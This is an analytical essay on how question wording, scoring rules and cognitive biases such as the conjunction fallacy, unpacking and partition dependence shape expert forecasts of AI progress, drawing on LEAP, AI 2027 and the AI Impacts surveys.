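In reply to Karger, titotal argued that readers can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel if he gives only one number. A forecaster might say 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or because she thinks the panelists will answer at random. The Bob example is a good reason to ask about the panel, but FRI also wanted to report what experts believe about AI, and it needed a second question to do that.

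Karger also thought critics were giving the error too much weight, since the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. This is fair, and titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report. But the question still mattered, because only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and FRI had cited this one twice in its launch post.

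### Scoring forecasts against other people's judgement

Murphy initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities. He called the method "intersubjective resolution", meaning that a group's judgement replaces an observed outcome, and cited two papers on the idea.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe one of them in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. They wanted to score forecasts immediately instead of waiting years for the outcome, so they replaced the outcome with a proxy, which is another estimate of the event's probability. If a forecaster says 60% and the proxy is 70%, her squared error is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. They prove that this rewards honest forecasts only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the event's true probability on average, even if individual proxies are too high or too low.

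The researchers tested the method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, using 5,728 forecasts by 426 people. For each question they took the average forecast and moved it further from 50%, so that an average of 70% became a proxy of about 84%. Scores against these proxies predicted how accurate people would be on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did. Witkowski and colleagues caution that a proxy built from forecasts will be slightly biased in practice. Forecasters paid by this method might also all do well by coordinating on a dishonest answer.

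LEAP's vote share is a much worse proxy for the probability of rapid progress. The expected vote share equals that probability, whatever its value, only if every panellist recognises rapid progress when it happens and nobody reports it when it doesn't. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believed the probability was 23% would expect to score better by answering 35% than 23%. The theory therefore supports paying people to predict the vote, but it doesn't justify treating their predictions as probabilities of rapid progress.

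The other paper, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), describes a method in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will predict. The XPT used a version of it for questions about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might encourage accuracy. Forecasters who can't communicate have to settle on an answer that everyone else will also find obvious. If they all expect the others to try to be accurate, the obvious choice is their best estimate of the truth.

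Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict their peers, on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and scored others against what actually happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that predicting one's peers needn't make forecasts worse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed using the method with top forecasters to improve estimates of catastrophic risks.

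But in reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict their peers' forecasts, which are themselves probabilities. If the peers give an event a 20% probability, the correct answer is 20%. LEAP's panelists will instead each vote for one scenario. If they all think the rapid scenario is a slightly better match than the moderate one, it will get 100% of the vote. The experiment doesn't show that a forecast of such a vote can be used as the scenario's probability.

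### Better questions

In place of the vote-share question, titotal suggests three separate questions:

- A. How probable are slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- B. How probable is it that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?
- C. If progress really is rapid in your view, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? (LEAP would repeat this for the other scenarios.)

Question A asks for the forecaster's belief directly, but nobody can score the answer objectively. LEAP could score B from the vote in 2030. C is harder to score because it depends on each forecaster's own opinion in 2030, so LEAP would have to ask everyone again. According to titotal, LEAP could score both B and C, and could drop either one to shorten the survey.

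If there is room for only one question, B is probably the best choice. It has a definite answer, and a forecast of that answer stays close to the probability of the scenario as long as the panel as a whole is usually right. However, a few unusual panelists could decide a close vote.

Karger's later survey on growth and jobs used a version of B. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of being an expert panel's most common choice in 2030. Karger and colleagues describe such answers as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario. This ignores the chance that the panel will be wrong, but it assumes less than treating a vote share as a probability does. The 14% is lower than the 23% from LEAP's experts, as we would expect from the arithmetic for an unlikely scenario. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the wording, because the surveys reached different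 people at different times.

LEAP itself used a similar format in the spring of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the eighth wave asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. This figure is the probability of a majority verdict, so forecasters don't have to guess how many panelists will dissent.

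## How detailed descriptions raise or lower probability judgements

The amount of detail in a question can affect the answer, even when the question plainly asks for a probability. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments whose descriptions of patients, suspects and diplomatic crises are much shorter than LEAP's scenarios.

### Details that make an event seem likelier

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. For example, every day when it rains and the bus is late is also a day when it rains. Adding a requirement to a scenario therefore can't raise its probability.

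In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people break this rule. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

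The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of a new group rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group was asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller, though that bet was less likely to pay.

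Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements. But when the pair was in a list of eight statements to rank, more than 80% of doctoral students in decision science made it, nearly the same share as among untrained undergraduates. Knowledge of the subject didn't help much either. Practising physicians ranked patients' symptoms by likelihood, including those of a woman with a blood clot in her lung. On average, 91% judged a typical symptom combined with a very unusual one (breathlessness and partial paralysis, for example) more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

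In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate, from 0.14% to 0.47%. (These are geometric means, which are less sensitive than ordinary means to a few very high answers.)

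Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. An analyst who hadn't thought of Poland would have learned from the version that mentioned it of another way a diplomatic break could happen, and might then have given the break itself a higher probability. The result is therefore partly evidence that people overlook ways for an event to happen.

But a plausible cause also seems to mislead people directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, 29% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the effect is once the cause has occurred, which is easier, and that this high estimate raises their estimate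 for the two together. An AI scenario has many such links between cause and effect if a company automates its programming, which speeds up its research, which leads to better AI.

### The arithmetic of a ten-clause scenario

Suppose a scenario has ten clauses and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The chance that all ten hold is 0.8^10, or about 11%, if the clauses are independent, and 80% if either all of them hold or none do.

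AI milestones are probably partly correlated, because the same advances would help with many of them. Suppose AI research has a 70% chance of going well and a 30% chance of going badly. Each of a scenario's ten clauses has a 95% chance of being true if research goes well and a 45% chance if it goes badly. Each clause then has an 80% chance overall, and the chance that all ten are true is 42%.

| How the clauses are related | All ten hold | At least eight hold |
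|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 68% |
| Partly driven by a common cause | 42% | 70% |
| Stand or fall together | 80% | 80% |

The right-hand column matters for LEAP because its panelists only have to choose the closest match. If they allow two failures in ten, a description's length lowers its probability much less. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the clauses would then give a forecast that is much too low. One who reads the description literally but doesn't multiply would be much too high on the literal question of whether every clause comes true.

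### Listing the ways an event could happen

Listing the ways an event could happen is different from adding requirements, because it leaves the event's probability unchanged. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. Psychologists call this kind of rewording "unpacking".

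Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's explanation, in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people attach probabilities to descriptions rather than to events. Each description A has a level of support, *s*(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose a detective is deciding whether a death was a homicide or an accident. If homicide has a support of 3 and accident a support of 7, she gives homicide a 3/10, or 30%, chance. A colleague then asks about "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". If this wording raises the support for homicide from 3 to 4, her estimate rises to 4/11, or 36%. If he had instead listed several kinds of accident and raised their support from 7 to 9, her estimate for homicide would have fallen to 3/12, or 25%.

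Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give two reasons why unpacking adds support. It can remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and it can make possibilities they already knew about more prominent. They write the assumption as

*s*(H) ≤ *s*(H₁ or H₂) ≤ *s*(H₁) + *s*(H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the only two ways for H to happen. A general description gets the least support, an explicit list gets at least as much, and separate judgements of each item add up to the most.

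Doctors show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average assigned 50% to "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They assigned a combined 69% to those three and "none of the above", although together these cover the same diagnoses as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis received 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

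In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for between one and ten years, and survival for longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When the researchers asked medical students about only two outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, the averages added up to 99%, which suggests that people don't inflate every outcome they are asked about. The researchers conclude that people overestimate the possibilities a question specifies and neglect those it leaves unspecified.

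Asking about a single AI scenario without describing the alternatives tends to produce a high probability estimate. LEAP guards against this by describing three scenarios at similar length and requiring their probabilities to add up to 100%.

Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% also prevents evidence that fits every option from raising every estimate. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford about one course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences. The four estimates should have added up to 100%, but they came to more for all but seven participants. The excess was larger for courses that fit all four subjects, such as statistics, than for courses that fit none, such as physics. Similarly, an impressive new AI model could raise forecasters' estimates for both the moderate and rapid scenarios if they judged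 them in separate questions, since it seems to support both.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Later experiments found that unpacking an event can lower its estimate, which support theory says should never happen. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students in Britain and the United States read short stories about people. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. The question was how likely she was to hate some types of pets, worded as "tarantulas or some other types of pets" for some students and "horses or some other types of pets" for others.

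| Wording | Average estimate across the stories |
|---|---|
| No example | 56% |
| Typical example (tarantulas) | 57% |
| Atypical example (horses) | 45% |

Logically, all three wordings describe the same event. Hadjichristidis and colleagues argue that people judge a category by its typical members. When they read "hates some types of pets", they already think of something like a tarantula, so mentioning one changes little. Mentioning a horse makes them consider a case they find implausible. The example had to be part of the description they were judging, since students who memorised a list containing "horses" before reading the plain question gave about the same estimate as everyone else.

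Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the estimate. This may be because people sometimes average the evidence for the items on a list instead of adding it up. If a typical case has a strength of 8 and an atypical one a strength of 2, they add up to 10 but average 5. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add when they think about how often things happen, and average when they think about how well a description fits. Forecasters have no frequencies for a world with autonomous AI researchers, so they may well judge by fit.

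### The pull towards equal shares

The number of options in a question also affects probability judgements. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the options they see. They call this "partition dependence", because the answer depends on how the researcher has divided up the possibilities. They suspect that people typically start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

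A simple model from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats the answer as a weighted mix of the evidence and an equal split. If *w* is the weight on equal shares and there are *n* options,

reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 1/*n*

A forecaster might believe a scenario has a 10% chance but give half the weight in her estimate to an even split among the options listed. With three options, she would report 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 33.3%, or about 22%. She would report 30% with two options and 17.5% with four. The same averaging lowers her estimates for likely outcomes, so with three options a belief of 60% becomes about 47%.

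The weight of one half is only illustrative, and LEAP's results suggest that many forecasters used less. A forecaster who puts half her weight on equal shares can't report less than 16.7% for any of three options. But a quarter of the superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 5% or less, so their weight on equal shares was at most 15%. A quarter of the experts gave it 10% or less, so theirs was at most 30%. The model can't distinguish whether higher answers came from a large weight on equal shares or a real belief in rapid progress.

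The wording of a question can suggest a partition, or a way of dividing up the possibilities, even if it lists no options. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested two. According to Peer Community In, a service that reviews research, Ding and Feldman repeated four of those studies in 2025 with 603 Americans. Their manuscript, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, reports support for partition dependence but describes it as more dependent on context than expected.

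### Anchoring

People often confuse this effect with anchoring, in which someone's estimate moves towards a number they have just considered. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime, although the "prosecutor" was a computer science student with no legal expertise.

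The anchor in that case was a particular value, whereas partition dependence requires only a set of options. Anchoring and partition dependence may still share a mechanism, because in both cases people seem to start from an initial point and stop adjusting too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that they stop when a further adjustment would feel too extreme.

Partition dependence fits Bouchard's worry about LEAP's scenario question better than anchoring does, because the question gave forecasters no probability or date to start from. If forecasters tend towards giving each of the three options a probability of one third, making all three scenarios more advanced shifts their probability towards more advanced AI. With the fourth option she wanted, an equal share would have been 25%.

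Other AI questions contain real anchors, such as a benchmark's current score or a well-known person's predicted date for human-level AI. These can raise or lower a forecast, depending on whether they are above or below the forecaster's own estimate.

### Whether superforecasters resist these errors

Superforecasters reason better about probability than most people, but the main study of their reasoning didn't test conjunction errors, unpacking or partition dependence. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compared superforecasters with less accurate tournament forecasters and with undergraduates in two online surveys.

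In one problem, a 40-year-old woman has a positive mammogram. Of women her age, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Among 1,000 women her age who take the test, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so her chance of having cancer is about 8 in 103, or nearly 8%. Many people still answer that she probably has cancer.

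| Task | Superforecasters correct | Other forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Similar problem about an HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

The superforecasters did best, but most of them still got the mammogram problem wrong. Across the five problems of this type, superforecasters who answered wrongly were generally as far off as the other groups. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from practice, because they had worked in teams in the tournaments, while the other forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability.

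These results make it plausible that superforecasters multiply probabilities when they see a long list of requirements. That would help with an obvious conjunction but less with unpacking, where a forecaster sees only one description and can't notice that different wording would have changed their answer. Mellers and colleagues also didn't test AI experts, many of whom know probability theory well, so the study can't show that superforecasters are more resistant than AI experts.

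### Autonomous research and the replacement of professions

Suppose one group of forecasters gets the question "Will AI do research on its own by 2030?" and another gets a longer version. In the longer version, companies automate programming, then experiments, then whole projects, until AI systems choose their own problems and publish results that specialists accept.

The chain of causes makes the longer version more convincing, as the mention of an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. If the longer version also names several discoveries, any one of which would count, the list unpacks the event and should raise the estimate further. But each stage that AI must complete without help is an extra requirement, so a forecaster can reasonably lower her estimate because of it. Reading the stages may also remind her of obstacles, such as the need for laboratories or for people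 to check the results.

Naming the jobs covered by a claim such as "AI outperforms people in most professions" should lower the probability people give it. The claim is about many jobs at once, and AI could fall short in any of them, so the list partly unpacks the alternative, which is that the claim is false. Naming kinds of accident is different because any one kind is enough for an accidental death.

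A forecast about automating a job may depend on which tasks the forecaster pictures. If she reads only "lawyer", she may think of someone drafting contracts, which AI does well. If the description mentions cross-examining witnesses and calming frightened clients, she has to consider tasks that seem harder to automate, which could lower her estimate. But a vivid account of a law firm run by AI might raise her estimate by making the idea easier to imagine.

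Suppose a forecaster assigns a support of 1 to autonomous research and 9 to everything else, which gives autonomous research a 10% chance. If a persuasive story doubles the support for autonomous research, her estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If a list of obstacles doubles the support for the alternative, her estimate falls to 1/19, or 5%. A description that does both leaves it at 10%. Presenting that description as one of three scenarios would then pull her estimate up towards a third. These theories don't specify the size of each effect in advance, so they can't predict the net direction for a particular AI question.

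### AI 2027, a detailed narrative

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that builds AI that can program better than any human by early 2027. China steals a copy. AI then takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, within the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it "in an engaging style".

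Such a story is clearly open to the conjunction objection. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about the Istanbul experiment, asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. If twenty independent steps each had a 90% chance of coming true, all of them would come true only about 12% of the time, and AI 2027 contains far more than twenty claims. Yet each step leads so naturally to the next that the whole story can seem more likely than its parts.

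A related objection is that the story runs too smoothly. Wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws could interrupt AI development, but each interruption is unlikely, so the most probable story leaves them all out. If there were ten possible disruptions, each with an independent 10% chance, the most likely course of events would include none of them, yet at least one would happen 65% of the time. Most disruptions would slow AI down, so the most probable story will tend to be too fast. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that scenarios favour a plan's success over its failure when each step is likely to work and the plan could fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

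The AI Futures Project called itself "highly uncertain" when it published *AI 2027*, and never claimed that everything in the scenario would happen. It also describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments might then start to intervene. Its main defence of the scenario, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), is that writing down a concrete, detailed path lets it measure how fast events are moving along that path and adjust its forecasts.

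A detailed scenario can be useful even though it will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Even if most of its details are wrong, it can still show whether progress is faster or slower than its authors expected. However, readers may come away thinking the scenario is more probable than its authors do.

The authors graded their own measurable predictions and reported in early 2026 that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, though the results varied widely.

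| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
| OpenAI earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

The best score was already 72% when the authors made the SWE-bench prediction, so AI achieved only about a fifth of the gain they expected. Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario's prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the overall figure to 75%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower category average because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power.

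They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice, and that programmers would adopt them before the general public did. These judgements are weaker evidence because the authors graded their own work and acknowledge that some of the text already described AI when they published it. Judging a story by whether events resemble it can also lead to the error people make in the Linda problem, because a few striking matches can outweigh several misses.

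FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that made independent forecasts for the project, had expected superhuman programming to arrive later than the authors did. Its forecasters found the story far-fetched in 2025, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were alarmingly close to reality. During 2025, the authors moved their own expected dates later, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

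At 65% of the original pace, AI would go from fully automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put this transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario becomes much more demanding in 2026. On a typical path at its pace, AI would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. METR's figure for this 80% time horizon was just over three hours for the Mythos preview in May. The horizon would have had to grow almost fortyfold in about seven months to keep up, and even growth of tenfold a year would have produced only a fourfold rise in that time.

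## What happens when an AI question is reworded

The psychology experiments suggest that wording affects AI forecasts, but they don't show by how much. To measure the effect, researchers have to split similar forecasters into random groups and give each group a different version of the question. Large random groups should hold similar views, so a big difference between their answers must come from the wording. Comparing two separate surveys is less reliable because the people, dates and recent news also differ.

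AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run large tests of this kind on AI experts. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to researchers who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts offered researchers $50 each and received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those it reached (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

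The wording effects in the 2023 forecasts are still informative three years later, because the people who saw different versions of a question all answered within the same two weeks.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked 1,714 of the researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when, for every occupation, unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption".

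*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance for every occupation by 2116. The dates are far apart even though the two events look almost identical. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could presumably do that job too. The gap is much smaller at the 10% level, where the dates are 2027 and 2037.

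In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the occupations date was more than 60 years later than the tasks date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the tasks date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Changing the wording moved the date about five times as far.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents in the occupations group might have allowed for wars or other disasters that stop research.

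Disruption can't explain much of the gap, though. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw 2023 answers. Among researchers who gave a probability for automation within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. For disruption alone to explain this difference, it would have to prevent automation in roughly 14 of every 15 futures where it would otherwise happen. Few AI researchers can have thought such severe disruption to science that likely within two decades.

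Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before the occupations group gave a date for full automation, they forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, whereas the tasks group didn't have to look for a hardest case. These questions draw attention to the ways full automation could fall short, just as listing professions does. Naming a late occupation also sets a minimum date, because someone who thinks a job won't be automated until 2100 can't consistently expect full automation in 2050.

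The jobs people named also count against a third explanation, that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Many of the AI researchers evidently thought that jobs like their own would be among the last to be automated. Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, but most of the jobs named, if they are hard to automate, are hard for other reasons.

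Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AI forecasting for RAND, write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", the opposite of what the question told people to assume. If forecasting specialists read it that way, some busy respondents probably did too. This misreading could add decades to their forecasts, because regulators, employers and customers can all delay the use of a technology that works.

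The misreading and the earlier questions about jobs are the most plausible causes, but the survey can't separate their effects because AI Impacts changed the definition, the instructions and the preceding questions at once. It could measure the effect of the job questions by asking them before the tasks question for a random half of that group.

The two events may also really be different. Connacher Murphy, LEAP's lead author, wrote in the discussion under Bouchard's post that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks means automating all occupations. An AI system might do each separate task well but be unable to decide what to do next or cope with interruptions, as an employee must. However, deciding what to do next is itself a task, so the two events differ only if respondents don't take "every task" literally.

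Even if the job questions did cause the gap, they may not have made the answers worse. Bouchard suggested a similar survey, in which AI researchers would estimate the probability of solving each of several technical problems, such as learning efficiently from video, and then of solving all of them. She couldn't tell whether this would bias people or get them to think about what matters. Similarly, thinking about surgeons may have made the occupations group too pessimistic, or it may have made them take the word "every" seriously.

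### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents ("fixed probabilities") gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half ("fixed years") gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for full automation of labour). The rest of the question stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test than the one with tasks and occupations.

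A forecaster with a settled view should give consistent answers in both formats. If she thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years, she should write "20" next to 50% in one and "50%" next to 20 years in the other. Adamczewski gives the median answers:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
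| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For tasks, researchers who had to name a probability for a given year predicted waits twice as long as those who had to name a year for a given probability. The median wait for a 50% chance rose from 20 years to 40, and the median wait for a 10% chance rose from 5 years to 10. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling, from 17 years to 34, after fitting curves to everyone's answers and averaging them. For occupations, the table allows a direct comparison only at 10%, where the wait rose from 40 years to 50.

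The published date of 2047 gives equal weight to the two question formats. One format alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the other about 2057.

The effect also appears in questions about a single job. When asked about retail salespeople, the median respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

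In all of the surveys, asking how likely a milestone is by fixed years has produced later forecasts than asking when it will reach fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and each may bias answers in a different way. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years might suggest that these are sensible times to consider. Asking when something will be 90% likely implies that it will almost certainly happen one day, so a person who sees a 30% chance that it never will can't answer honestly. Some people apparently responded by entering enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

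LEAP's experts may have a similar problem. Their median forecast was that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2030. In the same survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the longest task that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a best result of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Together these forecasts imply that the time horizon would more than double in about eight months and then take at least three years to do so again.

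That is not a randomised test, and the experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, though the first forecast shows no sign of this. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, are more consistent with each other.

### How much the analysis changes the date

A survey's headline date also depends on what researchers do with the answers. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves to get a mean probability for every year.

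The curves in the original paper are gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three points. Some of the fits were poor. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski redid the analysis with more flexible curves that match all three points exactly. This barely changed the overall result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

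Replacing the mean with the median mattered much more. At early dates, a few high answers pull the mean well above the median. At later dates, when most respondents are nearly certain, a few low answers pull it below the median. If a quarter of respondents think that full automation is centuries away, the mean can't rise above 75% for any date before they think it could happen.

Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, into a single forecast:

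| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 as the 50% date for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

He argues for combining them because people will remember only one number, and if they can choose between two, they will choose the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the tasks date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. As a result, the survey became known for the tasks date, 2047, although an equally reasonable version of the question had produced a date in the next century.

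It is less clear that 2073 is a better summary. If many people misread the occupations question as about adoption, averaging it with the tasks question mixes a forecast of what AI can do with a forecast of what employers will do. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median. He advises giving a range instead of a single year, with full automation most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

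The researchers disagreed more than that range suggests. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the combined answers ran from 1% to 60%. On occupations, estimates for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average near 50% describes almost nobody's view. Adamczewski concedes that some of this spread comes from the wording, and writes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

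### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a survey of the public. Alongside the XPT, FRI asked 912 college graduates how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer, given as a percentage, was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI gave examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for the chance in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which Bouchard noted is 750,000 times lower.

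This was a follow-up rather than a random split, and it introduced both a "1 in X" format and examples, either of which could have lowered the estimates. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% without considering anything smaller. The "1 in X" format makes smaller answers easier to give. But the examples may also have acted as anchors by suggesting that the right answer was tiny. The follow-up therefore can't show whether 1 in 15 million is closer than 5% to what the public believes.

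Bouchard's own forecasts show how an example can influence a person's estimate. She first put the chance of LEAP's rapid scenario at less than 1 in 10,000. She had not yet seen the instruction to ignore adoption, so she was judging a more demanding scenario. She then considered that a person has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of being struck by lightning over five years. The scenario would surprise her more, so she concluded that her estimate should be lower than that. She admitted that she didn't know how to calibrate probabilities that small.

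One FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less than the public. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, so the format was less likely to sway them, and superforecasters should be better at converting between percentages and odds. The employee also acknowledged that the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not paid much attention to this kind of wording when designing the tournament.

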